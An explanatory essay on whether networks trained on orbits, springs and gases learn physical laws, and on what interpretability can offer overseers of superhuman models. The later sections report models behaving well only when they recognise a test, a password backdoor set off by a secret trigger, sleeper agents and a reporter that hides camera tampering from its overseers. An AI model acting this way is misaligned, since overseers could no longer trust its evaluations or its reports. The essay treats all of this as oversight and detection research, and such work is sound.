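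5. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

If the network generalises from the state, its copies should make similar predictions for two orbits when the oracle does. But their predictions were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

The researchers then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the force vectors along the orbits of our own solar system's planets, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the predictions in terms of the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. Two of the five results are shown here with Newton's law:

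Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²
Network, first sample: F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)
Network, second sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

The second formula doesn't even depend on distance. An oracle given the true state recovered Newton's law on all five samples. But this oracle only looks up the two most similar states in its training data, so it contains no formula for gravity. The test therefore measures whether a network bases its answers on the masses and the distance, which it could do without having Newton's law.

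Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws from one test set, and the network's prediction for an orbit doesn't depend on which sample it is in. So the varying formulas are better evidence that no short formula fits the predictions than that the network switches between laws.

Missing information about mass is unlikely to be the main reason for the network's failure. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so m₁ can hardly be inferred from the planet's positions, which could have made the force impossible to work out. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They rescaled the forces in the solar-system test so that the masses didn't matter, and in the larger test they gave the network two force measurements from every system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with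 similar masses, where each mass does affect the motion, but the formula from that network, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was no better.

They ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models whose training data certainly included Newton's law. They gave each model an orbit with ten force values and asked it to fill in the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Current models are much stronger and might do better, but the result shows that a model can learn a law from text and still not apply it.

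### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's output. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, probably because every system in the fine-tuning data had a star of the same mass.

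Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulate a supernova, all of which predicted the explosion badly. A probe on the unchanged activations found almost no trace of the gas's energy, but a fully fine-tuned network predicted the energy with a correlation of 0.71, which it had evidently learned to do during fine-tuning.

This is a serious objection to reading the inductive-bias probe as a measure of what a network contains. It weakens Vafa and colleagues' practical point less, since people adapt large models by fine-tuning them, and knowledge lost in the process isn't much use. A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't establish that the network uses force. The probe's typical error was still about 25 percent, and the formula that symbolic regression recovered from it was an inverse-square term plus a leftover function of distance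 and mass. Force depends smoothly on position, so a probe might be able to compute it from almost any rich set of position features. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, but a probe on an untrained network of the same size would be a stricter comparison.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training setup instead. Vafa and colleagues' network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from scratch that neighbouring symbols mean neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. In the network's first layer, a circular orbit breaks up into four blurred clouds. Later layers must partly repair this, or the predictions couldn't be so accurate. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up.

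The new networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they took as input. The table shows the fraction of the variation in each quantity that a linear probe could account for.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian networks forecast more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who probed a Keplerian network only for force would have got a score of 0.9, and might have concluded that it had learned Newton's law imperfectly when it had probably learned Kepler's well.

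With only two positions, a network has few alternatives to force. For short steps, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

and all the stars in this dataset have the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the current position. Almost any network that predicts well from two positions must compute something close to it. If the stars had different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions wouldn't reveal how strong the pull was, and the network would need at least a third. The experiment shows that a restriction on the input can lead a network to represent force, but not that it would discover gravity under more general conditions.

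Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't alter the networks' internal representations. Someone could double the force represented in a Newtonian network and check whether the predicted path bends about twice as sharply. In a Keplerian network, changing the represented force should have little effect, while changing the represented ellipse should shift the whole path.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the separate symbols but also trained the network to report each planet's angular momentum, which depends on mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. The network with this extra task made better forecasts in all five matched pairs of training runs, and the average squared error fell from 0.86 to 0.14. But it did better in only three of the five pairs when compared with a network whose extra task involved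 a quantity that isn't constant, so learning about a conserved quantity may not explain all of the gain.

More accurate forecasts also didn't always follow physical law more closely. The most accurate of the main networks used the relative positions and motions of the bodies. Its position error was less than a third of that of a similar network without this feature, but its planets' angular momentum drifted more.

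### Physical quantities in larger models

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, a general language model with no special training in orbits or springs. They gave it a list of the positions of three masses joined by springs and asked it to forecast the third mass's motion. The forecasts improved as the list grew from 32 to 512 time steps. Some of the model's activations correlated with the energy of the system, and these correlations also grew stronger as the list lengthened.

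To see whether the model uses these activations, Song and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each direction in them contributes to the predicted numbers. Directions that correlated more with energy tended to contribute more. There was no such pattern for the masses' positions, which suggests that the model isn't just copying numbers from the prompt.

Calling this an "energy" feature may still be an overstatement. The motion is periodic and total energy stays the same throughout a run, so a feature could correlate with energy by tracking how widely the masses swing. A network needs the size of the swing to predict the motion, whether or not it represents energy. To separate the two, one could compare systems with equal swings but stiffer springs, which store more energy. One could also increase the feature's value and check that the predicted positions and speeds increase together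 in the right proportion.

Internò and colleagues used probes to look for energy in networks that simulate gases. For a turbulent layer of gas, symbolic regression on their probe gave an internal energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. This is weak evidence that the network learned the law, because pressure was one of its inputs. A well-fitted linear probe on the inputs alone should do nearly as well, since the energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the gas. Their probe on the inputs reached a correlation of only 0.32, probably because it had a separate weight for every input value and too few examples to fit them. Comparing the two probes therefore makes the network's contribution look larger than it is.

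For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the formula was

energy ≈ 1.45 × pressure + 0.42 × density × (outward speed)²

Internò and colleagues regard the second term as a valid correction, partly because it has the right units. But internal energy doesn't include the motion of the gas as a whole. If all the gas moved outwards twice as fast at the same pressure and temperature, its internal energy would be unchanged, but the formula would give a higher value. The term may still be a useful proxy in these simulations, where faster gas may also tend to be hotter. This example shows why *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, recommends checking any formula found in this way on new conditions and in limiting cases, as well as for its units.

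### Predicting well without the law

When researchers can't find the law in an accurate network, the network may be using a valid numerical method, a large collection of local rules, or a regularity that physicists haven't named. These three kinds of network can perform equally well on a test set, but they should respond differently to interventions and new conditions.

A network with a valid method should have a few internal quantities that play the same role on every input, as the matrix seems to in the frictionless spring. A Keplerian network also has a valid method, because fitting an ellipse is a good way to predict a single planet. The theory of a method can be used to predict where it will fail. A Taylor expansion fails on long time steps, and an ellipse fails when another planet pulls on the first. The network may fail sooner, because its neurons approximate the method only over the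 training range. But Kantamneni and colleagues' networks did predict springs with frequencies outside that range, which is hard to explain if they had only stored patterns.

If the network uses local rules, they should be easier to break separately. Disabling part of the network might ruin its predictions for long, thin orbits without affecting those for nearly circular ones. Errors might also jump where the network switches from one rule to another. Outside the training range, no rule would apply, so nobody could predict what the network would do. To look for such rules, researchers could group orbits by shape or distance and fit formulas to each group, rather than to random samples that mix different kinds of orbits.

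A network can also make systematic errors because it keeps only what prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The networks were at least partly grouping boards by their legal moves, which someone who looked only for the true board might have mistaken for a set of unrelated tricks.

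The case for an unnamed regularity would be strongest if a network predicted well in new conditions, interventions confirmed which internal quantity it relied on, and no known formula described that quantity. The spring with friction is a possible candidate, because the networks coped with a new kind of motion and the three proposed methods explained little of their activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may have found a new numerical method, or used a known one that wasn't on their list. One simple possibility is

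xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ − b xₙ₋₁

where the network works out a and b from earlier points. This rule is exact with little friction or a lot, and it never requires separate values for frequency and friction. Researchers would have to rule out familiar methods like this before calling the regularity new. If it did turn out to be new, the network might work far outside its training range, but people would have to find the limits by experiment, because they would have no theory to tell them.

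A network that has learned a physical law can still predict poorly in new conditions, because the law also needs the right constants. Christou and colleagues gave one network a separate component that learned the mechanics of a damped pendulum, and the network used it to make forecasts. When they lengthened the rod without giving the component the new length, its error in acceleration rose from 0.41 to 2.74 radians per second squared. A network without the component had an error of about 10 at both lengths. *LaWM* (2026) compares ways of predicting motion in real video. On types of motion that were missing from training, models with built-in mechanics did slightly better, with errors of 0.375 to 0.436, compared with 0.439 to 0.488 for the other models.

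The kind of error a network makes is often more informative than the size of the error. A model that predicts the wrong speed for a pendulum after someone changes the rod may have the right equation with an old constant. By contrast, Christou and colleagues' orbit networks, which had trained on one planet at a time, made worse forecasts when the researchers added a second planet that exerted no pull on the first. Under the law that generated the data, the second planet doesn't affect the first planet's path, so whatever these networks had learned depended on the number of bodies in the input list.

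## What each kind of explanation offers for overseeing superhuman models

Astronomers can check a network's forecast against the sky, whatever law the network has learned. People overseeing a superhuman model, one that outperforms the best human experts at its task, often have no such check because they may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. They then have to rely on an explanation of how the model works, and what that explanation must contain depends on what they want to find out.

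### Four tasks for an overseer

To notice deception, an overseer has to compare a model's statements with what the model represents as true. The overseer needs a concept-level explanation to state the hidden fact, but that explanation can be very partial. Barez and colleagues describe how an automated auditor might investigate a model that conceals a gender bias. The auditor trains a probe to read gender from the activations, then changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the model's decisions change. If they do, any statement by the model that gender played no part is false, and the auditor has learned this without finding the algorithm. It is harder to establish whether the model lied, since it may have no access to its own reasons, as was probably the case when Claude claimed to have carried the 1.

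Such a detector also has to catch the deception people worry about. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

To predict behaviour in new situations, overseers need something closer to an algorithm with a theory of when it works. The rounding account of carrying, for example, predicts which long sums a language model will get wrong. Nobody has such an account of how a large model behaves in general, but overseers can sometimes predict better with one well-chosen concept. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved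 well when it recognised one, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers then found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and subtracted it. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

The 8 percent figure is probably a better guide than zero, but some of it could be a side effect of subtracting the direction. To check, researchers could subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

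To find the cause of a failure, an overseer needs an algorithm-level explanation of one path through the network, from what set off the failure to the bad output. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a backdoor. When a secret trigger word comes before "The default admin password is", the model prints the password. An engineer adds noise to the input so that the model no longer prints the password, then restores the original activations of one MLP layer at a time. The engineer should look at the layer whose restoration does most to bring the password back. Repeating the test for each word of the prompt points to the trigger. The engineer can then edit that layer's weights so that the model stops at that point instead of printing the password. The engineer doesn't need an explanation of the rest of the model, but has to test the model again after the repair because networks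 often have backup routes.

A fault is harder to find when nobody has seen it happen. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes an "auditing game" that Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, used to practise finding such faults. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the change with interpretability tools alone, without looking at any of the network's mistakes. In a later version, one team trained a language model to have a hidden goal and other teams audited it.

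Certifying that a model will never do something is the most demanding task, because the explanation can't leave room for exceptions. People don't have to understand the explanation, so a compact proof like those for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers would be enough, as long as people accept the definition of the property it proves.

No such proof exists for a large model, and a search that finds nothing is a poor substitute. If a team examines 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no deception, a deceptive circuit could still be in the other 70 percent. Barez and colleagues recommend that the team claim only what it has checked, for example that it found no such circuit among the 10 percent of components with the highest importance scores. This is good advice, but such a limited claim gives a regulator very little assurance.

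### When nobody can check the translation

The auditor with the gender probe knew what to look for and had examples to train it on. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens when a model represents facts that people can't see, perhaps using concepts that people don't have.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system carries out the actions whose predicted video people like. Some actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and if someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the video can look just as it would if the diamond were safe. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it couldn't predict the video so accurately. The developers therefore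 train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond as being and translates this into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude.

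| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "Yes" | "Yes" | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | "No" | "No" | yes |
| A thief takes it and clumsily hangs a photo in front of the camera | "No" | "No" | yes |
| A thief takes it and alters the camera undetectably | "No" | "Yes" | no |

The reporters give different answers only in the last row, which is the case that matters. Mistakes in the human labels would make the problem worse, because a human simulator would reproduce them and score better than an honest reporter.

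Direct translation could be fairly easy if the predictor records what is at every point in space, because the reporter can then find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. But a predictor might use something so different from objects and places that no short rule connects it to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding that connection. They worry less about a model that represents the world as atoms, or through some grand theory of society, than about one that uses a messy mixture people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all.

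They go through a series of proposals and try to imagine a case that defeats each one. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have the person who planned the tampering label the video | The planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss | A reporter can simulate an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
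| Have AI assistants teach people more before they label | People could recognise subtler tampering | Teaching people what the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did |
| Prefer simple reporters | Looking up a fact seems simpler than simulating a person | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but the person stays the same |
| Prefer reporters that read early steps of the predictor's computation | The predictor has to work out the theft before it can finish the video | The predictor may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether a theft takes place |
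| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator ignores most of that state | A reporter can use the state as a source of random numbers, and pick any story that fits the video |

These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want a method that keeps working on models far beyond human ability, so they reject a proposal if it fails in any consistent story about what training could produce, however unlikely. Their argument includes no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

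Later experiments are more encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite models that learned to report hidden objectives with high accuracy, and a 2024 study that used activations to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well in ordinary tests while hiding other behaviour. But the experimenters knew the right answers, so the results resemble the first three rows of the vault table more than the fourth. Activation oracles have the same limitation because they are trained on questions people can already answer. Natural language autoencoders don't need such answers, but a false description can still give a good reconstruction.

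Researchers could create the situation in the fourth row artificially. They could train a reporter for a strong chess program on labels from weak players, then test it on positions that weak players misjudge but grandmasters judge correctly. If the reporter gave the same wrong answers as the weak players, it would probably be simulating them.

ARC's work on heuristic explanations might avoid translation. In the vault's training data, the video shows a diamond because there is one. An estimator could flag a video that shows a diamond for some other reason, even if nobody could identify the reason.

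### Do stronger models become harder to read?

The translation problem would be much less serious if stronger models used concepts closer to ours. Olah conjectured in 2019 that they do, up to a point. On his account, as Hubinger reports it, very simple models are easy to read, because a statistical model with a handful of coefficients has a plain meaning for each. Somewhat larger networks are harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused versions. As networks improve further, their concepts become clearer, until they reach roughly human ability. Beyond that, Olah expected concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien". (These would be machine-only concepts, which people might or might not be able to learn.)

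Olah's evidence for the middle of this curve was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Two networks with different designs are weak evidence for a trend. ARC's tiny networks fit the early part of the curve, since ARC has explained the smaller ones more fully than the larger ones. But the larger ones also have harder tasks.

The last part of the curve, where models exceed human ability, is the most important for oversight. The best evidence on it comes from chess. Probes detected many human concepts in AlphaZero, which also seems to have some that do not appear in human games. This suggests that a model can exceed human ability and still keep most of the concepts it shares with people. Chess may be a favourable case, however, because its rules limit which concepts are useful.

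A better test would use saved versions of one chess program, from its first games to superhuman play. Researchers could label features in each version in the same way and measure how much the labels help experienced players predict that version's moves. If Olah is right, the labels should become more helpful until the program reaches the level of the best players, and less helpful after that.

Models may also become harder to understand for reasons unrelated to their concepts. Google DeepMind mentions conversations with many turns, random choice of the next word, and use of outside tools. These make the whole computation longer and more complicated, even if every step is familiar.

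Hubinger thinks the final decline may come from assuming that the overseer is an unaided person. An "amplified" overseer, a person with AI assistants, might keep up. This is plausible, but an assistant that can explain everything a model has learned might cost much more to train than the model (see the second row of the table of proposals). Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

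### How precise an explanation has to be

Every explanation of a network leaves something out, and an omission that is harmless for one task can be serious for another. Dmitry Vaintrob writes in *Dmitry's Koan* that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

He describes two extremes. A simple table of which words tend to follow each run of two or three words closes most of the gap in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. If the untrained network had a loss of 10, the table a loss of 4 and the Llama model a loss of 2, the table would account for three quarters of the improvement. But even a small transformer predicts text better than the table, and nobody would say that the table explains Llama. At the other extreme, an explanation of everything in the network would have to include noise in the training data and accidents of the training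 run.

An explanation also can't be expected to cover everything that improves the model's predictions. Networks can use spare capacity to memorise text. If fans of an obscure book have posted the same quotation a few dozen times, a model may memorise it, and this slightly improves its predictions even on new text. Vaintrob thinks a good explanation can mention that some weights store quotations like this and leave out the details.

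He proposes a way to choose the precision deliberately. Let w* be the trained weights. The researcher picks a loss L somewhat worse than the trained network's, then chooses weights w at random from those that satisfy

w is close to w*, and loss(w) ≈ L

An algorithm that mixes training steps with random noise can find such weights, usually with more compute than fine-tuning but less than retraining. The degraded network should lose memorised details first and keep its general methods. A researcher who has found a circuit in the original network can repeat the experiment on the degraded one to check whether the circuit remains. Vaintrob suggests deciding how much to let the loss rise by using the gap in loss between the model and a much better one. For Claude 2, this could be the gap between it and a far more advanced Claude.

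The method suits someone who wants to know how a model adds or follows grammar. It could badly mislead someone looking for the password backdoor, because a response to one trigger word is the kind of memorised detail that the degraded network would lose. A backdoor triggered once in a million conversations hardly affects average loss, so an account of 99.99 percent of a model's behaviour could omit it and still be excellent for most other purposes. Vaintrob doubts that loss is always the best measure of precision, and it clearly isn't the best measure for rare dangers.

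### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Developers have so far worked with partial explanations. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used one direction in the model's activations. During the development of Opus 4.6, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder helped Anthropic trace the unexpected Russian replies to faulty training examples. In both cases, the researchers found evidence about a specific problem, while most of the model remained unexplained.

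Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks more of the field should work this way. In December 2025 it announced it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now prefers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for problems people expect with future ones. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

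The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The team learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features could be trusted. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on a few sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But on Sonnet 4.5 they did no better than the direction Anthropic's researchers chose, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

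In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of full understanding. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. With a proper debugger, a programmer notices many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

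Gao thinks progress has been faster than the pessimists allow. The circuit researchers found in 2022 for the John and Mary sentences contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits come from models the team trained specially to have few connections, and Gao says every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

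One commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible because models learn so much detail about the world. Even a perfect answer to one narrow question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it. This is a strong objection to certification by human understanding, but a weaker one to Gao's debugger, since a programmer can find a bug without proving that the rest of the program is correct. Another commenter objected to the pragmatic approach because developers who use an internal signal to improve a model may train the model to hide that signal. This commenter thought that deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the problem at its source.

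In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one reader raised a different complaint. They argued that planning research around its likely impact within ten years discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that internal methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and work without examining the model's internals, so the research that survives may be whatever competes best, whether or not it produces understanding.

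The two programmes are less opposed than their names suggest. Google DeepMind says that an additional researcher will probably achieve more outside ambitious work, but it doesn't say that ambitious work should stop. On present evidence, its view seems right for noticing problems in current models and finding their causes. It is much less clear that it's right for certification, because no amount of partial evidence is enough to certify a model.

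In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues divide the field into six programmes and rate each on how well it scales to large models and how well it would withstand a model that tries to deceive its examiners.

| Programme | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve particular safety problems without full understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole computation | Low | High |
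| Developmental | Describe how abilities form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and change what training will produce | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Have AI systems carry out the analysis | Medium | Low |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but no programme gets "high" in both columns, and an overseer of a large superhuman model would want a method that does. For auditing a model before release, the survey suggests behavioural tests, probes and automated auditors rather than complete circuits, which nobody could produce for a model of that size.

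The survey also lists among the field's open problems what it means to understand a network mechanistically, which it calls the ontology question. A researcher who labels a feature a "borzoi detector" has chosen both the words and the level of detail, and another researcher could fit the same evidence with a different description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined. If they are right, researchers could reject descriptions whose steps don't match the network's. More than one description might still remain, and Barez and colleagues leave open whether that is acceptable.

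Whether an overseer needs to know which of two explanations is right depends on the task. Suppose two descriptions of the password backdoor both predict that a certain edit will remove it. An engineer making that edit can use either. But if one of them implies that a second trigger word would still work, a regulator can't certify the model until someone finds out which is right.

### What a proof checker can replace

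Some oversight needs no explanation of the model. Suppose an AI system proves a mathematical conjecture that has been open for years, Lean (a program that checks formal proofs step by step) certifies the proof, and human experts go through it and understand it.

The experts understand the proof without needing to know anything about the model's features or circuits. The certificate would be just as good if the model had used concepts that no person could learn. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, but they can do that by reading a short piece of mathematics, without examining the network.

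People can oversee other work in this way if they can state exactly what a correct result is and check the result itself. For example, a model might write a sorting program together with a proof that the program always sorts correctly. Certifying a model can come close to this when the property to be proved is as exact as "outputs the largest number". But that proof is about the model's weights, and someone or something has to find structure in the weights to keep the proof short enough to be useful.

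Noticing deception, predicting behaviour and finding the cause of a failure all require information about the model itself, but a certificate shows only that a proof is valid. A valid proof is no evidence that the model which found it would be honest about something else. The certificate also doesn't cover what else the system did while looking for the proof, such as which files it opened.

The vault can't be handled like a proof either, because people can inspect only a video, and even a perfect video doesn't establish that the diamond is there. The vault's owners could use a proof checker for part of the problem by asking the model for lock software and a proof that the software never opens the door without the right key. They would still need another way to find out whether a thief had come in through the wall and replaced what the camera sees.
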